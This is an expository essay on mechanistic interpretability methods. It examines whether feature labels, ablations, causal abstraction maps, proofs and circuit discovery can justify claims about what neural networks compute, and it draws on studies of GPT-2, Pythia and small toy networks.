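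Cammarata started an early project at OpenAI to label GPT-2 XL's neurons. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026), he could interpret 1.7% of them in 2023 but now thinks that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. The network hasn't changed, so the difference must come from better tools or a different standard. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspects the standard, and objects that Cammarata defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026).

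A low score is also hard to interpret. The forum post *How a failed experiment broke (and fixed) my view on feature labels* describes an attempt to label 40 SAE features from Gemma 3 27B in three ways. All three sets of labels scored close to chance on the detection and fuzzing tests. For one set, a language model wrote each label from the five texts that activated the feature most, and the experimenter tested the label on the next ten. One label mentioned Redbubble, a website that sells printed goods, which fit the top three texts. But the seventh text was a note about a software repair, and the eighth was about an Indian bandit.

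The post concedes that this way of dividing the texts was inadequate. The labels might be bad, or they might describe only the feature's strongest activations. The feature may also have no single meaning, in which case the decomposition is at fault and no label would have scored well.

For some features, predicting activations is the wrong test. The post discusses an attribution graph that Anthropic published for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". One feature in the graph is labelled "say a capital", which fits the words that *follow* its activation better than the words that cause it. The researchers labelled the features by hand and merged them into larger groups before concluding that the model first identifies Texas and then its capital. The post notes that they reported no scores for the labels. The conclusion could still be right, but the evidence for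 it has to come from interventions.

### Networks that have learned nothing

Comparing a group of neurons with random neurons from the same network shows whether the group is unusual, but not whether the method would have produced an equally convincing explanation of a network with nothing to explain. To test that, researchers need a null model, such as the networks with random weights in Méloux and colleagues' discussion of the dead salmon.

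In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on both trained transformers and transformers with random weights, then automatically labeled and scored the resulting features. The scores were similar for both kinds of transformer across layers and model sizes. A random transformer has learned no concepts, but it still passes along information about its input tokens, so a feature may reliably respond to a certain word and be labeled accurately.

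The labels of features in a random network can therefore be true descriptions of what activates those features. But they don't support the claim that training gave the network these concepts, or that the network uses them. Heap and colleagues' result shows that a good average score for labels is evidence of a learned mechanism only if it is clearly better than a random network's score. It doesn't show that the features of trained networks are meaningless.

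Yavuz's experiments illustrate why one control is not enough. The random-neuron control revealed no problem with the capitals group, but swapping in activations from other questions did. A network with random weights would not have helped, because it can't answer the questions.

### Proofs

Tests on a sample of inputs don't show how a network behaves on the rest. Jason Gross and colleagues (2024) explored a stricter method in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They studied small transformers trained to output the largest of several numbers, and used explanations of how the transformers work to prove lower bounds on their accuracy.

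One can always prove a network's accuracy by running it on every possible input. For four numbers from 0 to 63, that takes 64⁴ runs, about 16.8 million. An explanation of the network can shorten the proof. Suppose the explanation is that an attention head attends most strongly to the largest number and copies whatever it attends to. One can then check from the weights that attention increases with the size of the number and that the head copies each number correctly. One also has to show that the remaining terms are too small to change the answer. This takes far fewer steps than checking every input.

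If the head doesn't copy the number it attends to, a proof that relies on copying will either fail or guarantee only a low accuracy. Proofs therefore test role and algorithm more strictly than sampling does. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and that explanations more faithful to the network gave tighter bounds. This gives some support to the view that an account of the steps needs true descriptions of the parts, at least if it is meant to guarantee anything about untested inputs.

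However, a proof shows only that the quantities in the network behave as stated, so two researchers could accept the same proof and disagree about what a quantity represents. Another explanation might also give an equally good bound, which researchers who have since applied such proofs to networks trained on group operations have to consider. The method has mostly been practical for very small networks, because large ones contain many small deviations from any simple explanation. The proof has to allow for the largest error each deviation could cause, and these errors add up until the guarantee is useless.

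### Which tests bear on which claims

In the table, "partly" means that a test can rule out some descriptions but will usually leave several others standing.

| Test | Membership | Wiring | Role | Content | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Yes, but includes constant signals | No | No | No | No |
| Mean or resampling ablation | Yes, for signals that vary between the inputs | No | No | Partly | No |
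| Patching in both directions | Yes | Partly, by revealing backups | No | Partly, if the inputs differ in one respect | No |
| Path patching | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly, if the inputs differ in one respect | Partly |
| Sufficiency, necessity and minimality | Yes, relative to the ablation | Yes, if the test covers edges | No | No | No |
| Causal scrubbing | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly, since over-detailed labels pass | Yes, on the tested inputs |
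| Random neurons or circuits as a control | Shows whether the group is unusual | Only for random circuits | No | No | No |
| Random-weight networks as a control | No | No | No | Shows whether a label's score is informative | No |
| Models with known circuits | Checks the method | Checks the method | Checks the method | Checks the method | Checks the method |
| Proofs of accuracy | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Yes, on every input the proof covers |
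| Scoring a label by its predictions | No | No | No | Partly, for what activates the feature | No |

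## Whether any structure can be made to fit any network

Researchers who test whether a network runs a particular algorithm usually find the alignment map by searching for one that passes the test. If they search among enough maps, one may pass regardless of what the network is doing, and passing is then hardly evidence that the network runs the algorithm. Philosophers have argued about a similar problem for almost a century.

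### Newman's objection

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) Bertrand Russell claimed, in the words of Demopoulos and Friedman, that our knowledge of the external world is "purely structural". On this view we can know the formal pattern of relations among things, but not what the things or relations are. The mathematician Max Newman objected in 1928 that this leaves us knowing almost nothing. Suppose someone tells us only that three objects stand in *some* relation that puts them in order. We can call any three objects A, B and C and list the pairs "A before B", "B before C" and "A before C". This list is already a relation with the right structure, so all we have learned is that there are three objects.

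Votsis writes in *Is Structure Not Enough?* that Newman's paper went almost unnoticed until Demopoulos and Friedman revived it in 1985. One way to avoid the objection is to say which relation we mean. If "before" means "was born before", three people either stand in that order or don't, but then the claim is no longer purely structural. Votsis defends Russell, arguing that Newman never showed that structural claims are uninformative. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, thinks whether the objection succeeds depends on how we read Russell. If Russell meant only that some relations with the right pattern exist, his claim is about the number of objects. If he meant that we know the structure of the relations that actually hold, we know a good deal, though not which object is which.

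Newman was writing about physics, so his objection applies to neural networks only by analogy, and it doesn't undermine every structural claim about them. When Wang and colleagues claimed that head 8.6 affects the answer by way of head 9.9, the architecture had already fixed the two heads and path patching fixed what "affects" meant, so nobody could redefine either to make the claim true. The claim that a network runs a certain algorithm is more vulnerable to the objection, because it may mean only that *some* alignment exists between the two. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) suggests that interpretability work comes close to "eliminative structuralism" when it treats networks as graphs and downplays individual units. On that view, only structures exist and entities are just nodes in them, so anyone who takes it literally needs an answer to Newman.

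### Four hidden states and two algorithms

An invented network shows how the problem arises. It receives two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 only if both are 1. Its hidden layer has a different state for each of the four possible inputs. Here are two algorithms for the task:

- the *storing* algorithm keeps a, then outputs 1 if both a and b are 1;
- the *comparing* algorithm works out d, which is 1 if a and b differ and 0 if they match, then outputs 1 if b is 1 and d is 0.

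We can label the same four hidden states to suit either one.

| Hidden state | Input (a, b) | Output | Storing labels (a, b) | Comparing labels (d, b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Q | 0, 1 | 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| R | 1, 0 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| S | 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |

The base is the input that produces Q, and the source is the input that produces P. Under the storing labels, we copy the value of a from P. It is 0 in both states, so the network stays in Q and outputs 0, which matches the storing algorithm. Under the comparing labels, we copy the value of d from P, which changes Q's label from (1, 1) to (0, 1). That is S's label, so we put the network into S, and it outputs 1. The comparing algorithm also outputs 1, because b is 1 and d is now 0.

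The same is true for every other base and source, so both algorithms have an interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1. To show this, we used only the facts that the network has four distinct hidden states and gives the right outputs. With free labelling, the claim that the network first checks whether its inputs differ therefore adds no information about its steps beyond those two facts.

### The theorem

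In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Denis Sutter and colleagues prove that this happens very generally. Take any network that solves a task and any algorithm that solves the same task. Some alignment map will make the two agree on every interchange intervention, provided that:

- the possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could list them one by one, as with texts;
- different inputs produce different hidden states in every layer;
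- every output is reachable from every layer, meaning that some hidden state there would make the network produce it;
- the network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a neuron of its own, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer;
- the network gives the right answer on every input.

The map must also be reversible, so it can't merge two hidden states into one. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights meet the second condition with probability 1, if their weights and activations are exact real numbers. The third condition can fail because some language models have words they can never rank first, but this seems rare in practice.

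The proof builds the map one layer at a time. The inputs are countable, so the hidden states that occur in a layer are countable too. A single coordinate can take uncountably many values, so the map can give every state new coordinates, each of which alone identifies the state. Every coordinate then contains all the information about the input. One can therefore assign any variable to any coordinate and find the variable's value with a lookup table.

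The interventions are harder to match. Copying one coordinate from another run creates a mixture of coordinates that no input produces. The map so far doesn't specify which hidden state such a mixture stands for, so whoever is building the map can choose. They work out what the algorithm would output after the same intervention, then pick an unused hidden state that makes the network give the same output. The third condition guarantees that such a state exists, and because networks are continuous, there are uncountably many nearby. The spare coordinate preserves the information for the next layer, where the construction starts again.

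The map therefore agrees with the algorithm because its builder put the algorithm's answers into it. Sutter and colleagues call this "a form of extreme overfitting". The theorem doesn't show that anyone could find such a map from limited data, or that a map they found would work on new examples.

### Maps that researchers can find

Sutter and colleagues therefore ran experiments with three kinds of map. For the simplest, they left the activations as they were and looked for groups of neurons. The linear map applies an orthogonal matrix, which rotates the activations and may also reflect them. For the non-linear map, they trained a separate reversible neural network to transform the activations.

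The first task was hierarchical equality, in which a network decides whether two pairs of shapes are alike. The network was a three-layer multilayer perceptron with 16 neurons per layer, and it was more than 99% accurate. Linear maps aligned it well with the algorithm that checks each pair first, but IIA fell substantially in the third layer. With a ten-layer non-linear map, IIA was close to perfect in every layer, which removed the apparent evidence that the network no longer kept the two results separate by the third layer.

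They then tried the first layer of a network with random weights. The most complex map reached an IIA of more than 80%, although this network had never learned to compare anything. (The task has only two possible answers, so 80% is less impressive than it sounds.)

None of the maps tested worked for one algorithm, which copies the first shape into a variable and works out everything else at the end. IIA stayed around 50%, even though the theorem suggests that a suitable map should exist. Further experiments indicated that the hidden states contained the shape but the reversible network wasn't powerful enough to isolate it. Limits on what researchers can train therefore rule out some alignments in practice. These limits are a poor safeguard, since a better training method could remove them.

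The second task was indirect object identification (IOI), with Pythia language models of 31 to 410 million parameters. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB ("A and B … A gave it to B") or ABBA. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task. In the middle layer of models with random weights, non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100% at every size. For the two smallest models, the maps did worse after training than with random weights, perhaps because the models' activations had become less varied.

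These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task. A random transformer can't, but its activations still differ from one sentence to another, so the map can learn to tell ABAB from ABBA itself and write in whatever activations make the model output the right name. The high IIA reflects what the map and the network can do together, and in a random network the map probably accounts for most of it.

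Results during training are more encouraging. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn IOI at around step 3,000. An eight-layer map was nearly perfect before and after that point, so its score didn't reflect the change. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training went on, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model, roughly following the model's accuracy. We would expect this if training made the model represent the sentence pattern in a simpler form. Sutter and colleagues lean towards seeing this as support for linear representations but say they can't justify it formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may have learned part of the task.

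### Implementing an algorithm and explaining a network

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) compares the theorem with arguments Hilary Putnam and John Searle made about computers. If running a program required only a mapping from an object's states to the program's, far too many objects would run far too many programs. David Chalmers replied that the object must also have parts whose causal relations mirror the program's. Causal abstraction makes that requirement precise, and Sutter and colleagues show that the requirement is still too easy to meet when the mapping is unrestricted.

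Geiger, Harding and Icard nevertheless accept that a network implements every algorithm that fits it in this way. They reason that the map provides control, at least in principle, because it matches each change to the algorithm's variables with a change to the network that has the same effect. But they don't think every true claim of this kind explains much.

One of their examples suggests that such a claim may imply little about wiring. The ordinary algorithm for comparing two pairs of shapes checks each pair and uses both results to compute the answer. Their alternative circuit computes the whole answer in one step. It also records whether the first pair matches, but never uses that record. A reversible relabelling still turns this circuit into the ordinary algorithm. Imitating a change in the first pair's result requires both changing the record and replacing the rule that computes the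 answer. The relabelled diagram therefore has an arrow from the first pair's result to the answer, even though the corresponding record in the alternative circuit has no effect.

So showing that some alignment exists isn't enough to support even a claim about wiring. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that exact agreement under interventions doesn't show where in the network each variable is represented. Structural claims need some restriction on the map, and the proposed restrictions differ in how much they assume about the parts.

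### Restricting the map

Many researchers allow only linear maps. Suppose the invented network stores a in one neuron and b in another, and outputs 1 when their sum is more than 1.5. Under this restriction, the storing labels fit without any transformation, but the comparing labels don't fit under any rotation. If we copy d from state P into state Q, the comparing algorithm requires an output of 1, so the two neurons must add up to more than 1.5. Copying the value along a single direction can't raise their sum above about 1.21, and copying both neurons gives P, which outputs 0. If the network had instead stored d and b, and output 1 when b − d was more than 0.5, the comparing labels would fit and the storing labels would not.

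The restriction therefore distinguishes two networks that free labelling can't. It relies on an assumption about the parts, that a network stores its variables along directions in activation space. This is plausible because later layers can easily read information stored along a direction, and Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model represents non-linearly. But they cite small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, that do use a non-linear code. In these networks the direction of an activation stores which symbol occurred, and its size stores the position. A researcher who allowed only linear maps could wrongly conclude that these networks don't represent the positions separately.

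The linearity assumption concerns the format of the parts, not their meaning. One can assume that variables are directions and still label a direction wrongly, as with the node that might detect either any negation or an odd number of negations. Assuming linearity therefore commits one to much less than describing every component does. Sun and Toneva go slightly further by defining a representation with linear maps that can't lengthen any vector. This limit stops a map from amplifying a very faint signal, but the choice of limit is another assumption about the network.

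Another proposal is to allow any map but penalize complexity. A simple map that aligns an algorithm fairly well might then beat a complicated one that aligns it perfectly. The results for the 410-million-parameter model suggest that this could work, since the simpler maps improved as the model learned. But it is hard to decide how large the penalty should be. Researchers had the same argument about probes, and Sutter and colleagues say that they never resolved it. Linear maps can also be complex. A rotation of a layer with 1,000 activations has 499,500 adjustable numbers.

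Researchers can roughly estimate how much of a fit is due to the map itself by fitting the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network and seeing how much better it does on the trained one. By this standard, the eight-layer map's perfect score on the 410-million-parameter model is no evidence for the structure, since the map did just as well before training, but the linear map's score is some evidence. This control doesn't require any assumption about what the parts represent. It still measures complexity relative to the network's own activations, so it assumes that the right description is simple in those terms.

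Testing a map on unseen inputs requires the fewest assumptions. Sutter and colleagues' maps usually worked on new examples of the same kind, which is one reason their results are troubling. But when the IOI test sentences used names that weren't in the map's training data, IIA was low. A map that had found a variable for the sentence pattern should have worked with any names, so this map had probably learned something about the particular names. The failure is evidence against that map, but another map might have found the variable.

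Geiger, Harding and Icard think generalisation makes an algorithm explanatory. Suppose a child is shown two shapes and two faces, and can tell whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. If we explain this by saying that she first checks whether each pair matches, we should expect her to succeed when arrows replace the faces. They cite Jing Huang and colleagues (2025), who used linear maps to find causal variables in language models. These variables helped predict the models' behaviour on variants of a task, such as one with prices in an unfamiliar currency.

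We can rule out a map by testing it on new inputs, without deciding what the parts represent, which supports the view that researchers can study structure first. But the invented network has only four possible inputs and we have used them all, so we can't distinguish the two algorithms without restricting the map. A language model always has more inputs to test, but a map that works on new names may still fail on new sentence structures.

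The remaining option is to use a theory to decide which maps count. Some philosophers would allow only "natural" groupings of a system's states, and others would first require an independent account of what the states represent. The second requirement would make structural claims depend on component descriptions from the start. Geiger, Harding and Icard prefer maps that pick out representations "native to how the system works", and they think finding such maps will require knowing how the system learns. They expect the right restrictions to differ between kinds of system and task. This seems plausible, but for now it is more a research programme than a usable test.

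All of these proposals require a researcher to assume something about a network's parts in order to claim that the network runs an algorithm. Except for the independent account of content, they require only assumptions about the form of the representations, or success on new inputs. Those assumptions could be correct even if the researcher is wrong about what a particular part represents.

### When a linear map misleads

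Linear maps can mislead researchers even when they have only one dimension. In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described what they called an interpretability illusion. As Sutter and colleagues summarise it, changing a subspace can alter a model's behaviour by activating a parallel pathway instead of directly controlling the feature the researcher has in mind.

A layer with two neurons is enough to show how. The first neuron, h₁, is 1 if the input has some property and −1 if it doesn't, but no later part of the network reads it. The second neuron, h₂, is 0 on every input, though later parts would respond if it changed. The network gets its answer by another route, which carries a value r that is also 1 or −1:

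score = r + 2h₂

On ordinary inputs the score is simply r. Now take a base input with the property, so h = (1, 0) and r = 1, and a source input without it, so h = (−1, 0). Suppose a search for the property settles on the direction u = (1, 1)/√2. The base activation has a component of 1/√2 along u and the source has −1/√2, so copying the source's component means adding −√2 × u, which is (−1, −1):

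(1, 0) + (−1, −1) = (0, −1)

| What the researcher copies from the source | h afterwards | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0) | 1 |
| The first neuron | (−1, 0) | 1 |
| The second neuron | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Both neurons | (−1, 0) | 1 |
| The component along u | (0, −1) | −1 |

Only the last intervention flips the answer. The reverse swap also works, since it gives h₂ = 1 and changes the score from −1 to 1. The direction therefore has a perfect IIA as the variable for the property. But it combines two neurons, and the one that records the property has no effect on the output. The other can affect the output but has the same value for every input. Copying along u uses the first neuron's value to change the second, which then changes the output as it never does without the intervention.

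The label "the network uses this direction to represent the property" is wrong here, and so is the structural claim that the property reaches the answer through this layer. Both errors come from choosing the wrong part. In contrast, one could put the two name-suppressing heads in GPT-2 small in the right place in the diagram and still mislabel them.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied to Makelov and colleagues in 2024, with Atticus Geiger an author of both papers. According to Sutter and colleagues, Wu and colleagues argue that such illusions may be artefacts of particular ways of evaluating the method, and that whether they count as illusions depends on how one defines causality. The second argument seems right about the two-neuron layer. The direction u is a cause if a cause is anything whose alteration would change the output, but not if a cause has to make a difference in the network's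 ordinary operation. Their argument therefore supports the claim that u can be used to steer the network, but not the claim that u explains how the network normally gets its answer.

The table also suggests three checks. One is to copy the whole layer. Here that had no effect, which is suspicious if part of the layer carries the property to the output. Another is to see whether the network normally produces the patched state, and it does not produce (0, −1). The third is to split u into the part that later layers read and the part they ignore, then patch each separately. If the network used u to carry the property, the part that later layers read should have an effect by itself. These checks are harder to interpret in a language model. A whole-layer patch may do nothing because other components compensate, and few directions are perfectly constant or perfectly ignored, so an effect may be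 only partly spurious.

### Settling whether a restriction works

A convincing test of any restriction would use networks whose algorithms researchers already know. The researchers would fix the permitted maps in advance, then try to fit several algorithms that give the same answers. Only the algorithm the network runs should fit, and none should fit a network with random weights. The 600 networks that Sun and Toneva built for checking lists of ten numbers could be a starting point, although a restriction might pass there only because training on interventions favoured the right encoding. Networks trained on the task without interventions would be a harder test, but researchers would first need independent evidence of how they work.

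Nobody knows in advance which algorithm a language model uses, but researchers could look for inputs on which two well-aligned algorithms predict different outputs. They would have to fix both maps before running the model on those inputs. They could also use each algorithm to predict which new cases a model will get right after further training on a few examples. If the algorithms with simple maps consistently predicted better than rivals that fit only under complex ones, that would be good evidence for preferring simple maps. If they did no better, the preference for linear maps would look more like a convenience.

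## Whether the circuit found is the only one that fits

Several explanations can pass the same test even if a researcher allows only alignment maps that match each variable to particular neurons. More than one circuit reproduced the output of the network that computes A OR B, but that network was an invented example. To learn whether trained networks have the same problem, someone has to count the explanations that fit them.

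### Every explanation of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough that they could check almost every candidate circuit. Their first network computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each.

They first looked for circuits among all the subgraphs with a path from the inputs to the output. They ran each subgraph with every neuron and connection outside it deleted, and called it a perfect circuit if it gave the right answer on all the validation data. They found 85 perfect circuits.

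They then counted the ways of reading each circuit as a set of logic gates. A reading divides each neuron's activations into those that mean 0 and those that mean 1. It is consistent if each neuron's label always follows from the labels of the neurons that feed into it. An invented network with three hidden neurons shows how one circuit can have several consistent readings:

p = 2a + b, r = b, q = 1 if a and b are both 1 (otherwise 0)

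output = ½p + ½r − 2q

The neuron p takes four different values, so there are three places to divide them.

| a, b | p | r | q | Output | p read as "a or b" | p read as "a" | p read as "a and b" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If p means "a or b", the output is "p and not q", and r is not used. If p means "a", the output is "(p or r) and not q". Both readings are consistent, but they differ on what p does and where the network computes "a or b". The last reading fails because it gives the first and third rows the same labels for all three neurons, although those rows have different outputs.

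A reading can be consistent without correctly predicting the results of interventions. Suppose someone runs this network on (0, 1) and sets r to 0. The first reading predicts an output of 1 and the second predicts 0, but the network outputs ½. So both readings are wrong about the network, even though they fit its ordinary behaviour perfectly.

Méloux and colleagues found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per perfect circuit, and 45,543 in total. They counted only readings that assign each gate to a single neuron, so the full number would be higher.

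They also searched in the other direction, starting with two algorithms that build XOR out of simpler gates and looking for each one in the network. A mapping assigns each intermediate gate a group of neurons and a rule for translating their activations into 0 or 1. They called a mapping perfect if its interchange-intervention accuracy was 1, and discarded any that another perfect mapping extended. This left 159 perfect mappings, with some for each algorithm. So even a test based on interventions couldn't determine which of the two algorithms the network uses, or which neurons carry out the steps.

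Méloux and colleagues regard most of these explanations as incompatible, because they give different algorithms for the same behaviour or put the same algorithm in different places. Their count treats even two circuits that differ by one connection as incompatible, so the total overstates the problem. But two different algorithms with perfect mappings are still incompatible.

The numbers of readings and perfect mappings rise quickly with the size of the network. Méloux and colleagues trained networks on various two-input gates, with two hidden layers of 2 to 5 neurons. The median number of readings, summed across all the circuits in a network, rose from 38 at the smallest width to 910,000 at the largest. The median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians leave out networks where the search found nothing. No network had exactly one reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly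 one mapping.

In networks with three neurons per layer, Méloux and colleagues found significantly fewer explanations as they increased the number of gates the network had to compute at once from one to four. Beyond four, the number of explanations did not change significantly. A network that has to compute several gates probably has less spare capacity, and so fewer alternative ways to compute each one.

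It's unclear what this means for language models, which do far more tasks than these networks but are also far wider. Méloux and colleagues think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should show why. Their largest example is a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers, so if the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209. But they had made those last layers only three neurons wide, so they searched only a tiny network.

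### One task, different words

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In their main task, which is copying, the model reads five words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five again, and has to predict the target. They sorted words into four bands by how often the words occur in the models' training data, and used each band as one condition. A fifth condition mixed the bands, choosing words in proportion to their frequency. The rule for solving the task is the same in every condition.

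They used a method called ACDC, which goes through a network's connections and removes each one whose ablation barely changes the output. They ran it on three samples of examples for each model and condition, which gave 75 circuits. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of connections in both by the number in either:

overlap = connections in both circuits ÷ connections in at least one

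Circuits from different bands had an average overlap of 0.763 in the smallest model and 0.366 in the largest. Two circuits from the same band overlapped only slightly more, at 0.795 and 0.385, so most of the variation came from running the method again on new examples. The lower overlap in the largest model therefore doesn't show that larger models have separate mechanisms for rare and common words.

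Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested whether the differences between bands matter. They started with the connections that appeared in all five conditions and added those that appeared in only one, such as the condition with rare words, to see whether accuracy improved mainly on that condition, as it should if the added connections were specialised. The average improvement on the other conditions was 81% to 97% as large as the improvement on the condition the connections came from. Adding the same number of random connections improved accuracy by less than 3 percentage points.

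The connections present in all five conditions don't make a good circuit alone. They recovered 71% of the full circuits' accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Adding the connections found in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the gap with the full circuits in every model above 70 million parameters. Redundancy would explain why the smaller set falls short. If a network has two routes for some step, ACDC may keep one in some runs and the other in the rest, so neither appears in every circuit.

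Bayat Makou and colleagues also copied activations between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied activation at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same band. They take this as evidence that the bands share a computation. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the copying worked best late in the network, and at the last layer in two of these four models. The model may already have computed the answer by then, so the bands could share only the way they represent a finished answer.

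The circuits weren't perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words were 92.1% accurate on common words, but circuits found with common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the circuits for rarer words had more connections and included most of those in the circuits for common words. When they repeated the main tests on a grammatical task, choosing between "is" and "are", circuits again transferred well between frequency bands, but the advantage of the circuits for rarer words mostly reversed.

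A method that never finds separate mechanisms would also have produced these results, so Bayat Makou and colleagues ran a positive control. They trained ten small transformers on prompts that begin with one of two cues. After one cue, the model has to copy a token from the prompt, and after the other, it has to ignore most of the prompt and give an answer it memorised during training. In six of the models, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and memorised answers on multilayer perceptrons. Circuits for the same cue had an overlap of 0.789 and transferred almost perfectly, while circuits for different cues had an overlap of 0.211, and the connections specific to one cue didn't help with the other at all. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least in small models trained to have them.

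### Testing connections or whole components

The result also depends on what researchers remove when they test a circuit. Suppose an attention head sends its output to 51 components, and the circuit includes only one of those connections. An *edge-level* test keeps the head's normal output on that connection and replaces it on the other 50 with the head's output from a corrupted prompt. A *source-level* test keeps the normal output on all 51 connections, because the head belongs to the circuit.

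Bayat Makou and colleagues applied both tests to the connections found in all five conditions. In the smallest model, accuracy was 22 percentage points higher at source level than at edge level. In the largest, accuracy was 12% at edge level and 85 points higher at source level. A set of connections that could hardly do the task looked nearly faithful because the source-level test added all the connections the set lacked.

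Source-level tests can therefore support a claim about which components matter, but they provide little evidence about how those components are connected. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that most circuit studies have used these tests, including studies that compare circuits across tasks. Wang and colleagues' figure of 87% for the IOI circuit also came from a source-level test, so it supports their list of heads more than the connections between them.

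### One task, different settings

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026), a single-author preprint from August, kept the model (GPT-2 small) and the task (indirect object identification, or IOI) fixed and varied the analysis. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document their systems' general logic, and Mahale wanted to know whether two competent analysts using the same tool would write the same account.

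Mahale varied seven choices, including the search objective, ablation method, measure of success and sample of prompts, using only options from published code. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of whether early, middle or late layers were most important and whether the circuit was sparse, moderate or distributed.

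In 73.2% of pairs, the two circuits led to different statements. The most common statement (41.1%) was that the behaviour depends on a distributed circuit in the early layers. The next (28.5%) was that it depends on a sparse circuit in the late layers. Even when Mahale compared only circuits chosen by the same measure of success, 59.4% of pairs disagreed. Half of all pairs overlapped by 4% or less.

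These figures partly reflect the wide range of circuit sizes. About a third of the circuits had only 10 connections, and more than a quarter had 10,000. About 18% of all pairs consisted of one of each, and the two circuits in such a pair can't overlap by more than 0.1%. The statements also include circuit size, so those for such a pair would disagree even if both circuits were in the same layers.

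Mahale reports what happens without this problem. Among circuits of equal size, and with size left out of the statement, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed about which layers matter most. For random circuits of the same sizes, the figure was 38.2%. The methods were therefore finding something about GPT-2 small, but an analyst who changed the settings would still have had about a one in four chance of naming a different part of the network. (The comparison with random circuits is less useful above about 500 connections, because random circuits that large include nearly every component and so almost always produce the same statement.)

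Mahale also tested whether the circuits were right about the same examples. On average, two circuits agreed 60% of the time, counting cases where both were right or both were wrong. Some agreement happens by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The average kappa was 0.015, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Mahale concludes that these circuits can't be interchangeable versions of one mechanism, as Bayat Makou and colleagues would suggest.

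### Whether the two studies conflict

The studies differ in almost everything that could affect the answer.

| | Bayat Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Five Pythia models | GPT-2 small |
| Main task | Copying a word | Indirect object identification |
| What varied | The words and the sample of examples | Seven choices in the analysis |
| Connections per circuit | 400 to 3,600 | 10 to 10,000 |
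| Accuracy of the circuits | At least 80% of the full model's, above 70 million parameters | 51% to 95%, depending on size |
| Test of function | Accuracy on other conditions | Agreement on single examples, corrected for chance |

Many of Mahale's circuits barely did the task. If a right answer means ranking the right name above the wrong one, 51% is about what guessing would give, and nobody claims that a circuit performing at that level is interchangeable with one that works. Just over half of the circuits were found using a measure called comprehensiveness, which usually means how much worse a system performs without a given part. A few connections can score well on that measure even if they can't do anything by themselves.

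The two tests of function also measure different things. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that pairs of circuits in the four larger models agreed on 78% to 93% of examples. But the circuits' average accuracy in those models was 86% to 96%, and two circuits that accurate would agree on about 76% to 92% of examples even if their mistakes were unrelated. The agreement they found is therefore close to chance, so their circuits might also have a low kappa. Their better evidence is that a circuit found in one condition usually works in the others.

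"Interchangeable" could mean that two circuits do the task about equally well in the same range of conditions, or that they give the same answer on each example. Bayat Makou and colleagues' results mostly support the first, and Mahale's results count against the second. Both findings could hold for the same circuits, since two circuits can perform about equally well overall and still give different answers on some examples.

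Poor circuits don't explain all of Mahale's result, however. Kappa stayed at or below 0.047 at every size, even where accuracy reached 95%. Circuits that accurate give the same answer on most sentences, but where one fails barely predicts where another will. They might use different routes through the network, or the settings might be responsible, since one circuit could also make different mistakes under two kinds of ablation. Researchers could find out by testing accurate circuits of equal size under the same ablation and measuring both transfer and kappa. Mahale has planned a replication on Pythia-160M, one of the models Bayat Makou and colleagues used, though again on IOI.

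### Looking for rivals on purpose

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to find circuits that differed from each other, which neither of those two studies did. (Jingcheng Niu worked on both this paper and the one by Bayat Makou and colleagues.) The team looked for *sheaves*, which are circuits that can do a task with everything outside them set to zero. Their search learns a score for each connection that determines whether to keep it. It favours small sheaves that give the right answers and whose removal stops the rest of the network from doing the task. After finding one sheaf, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

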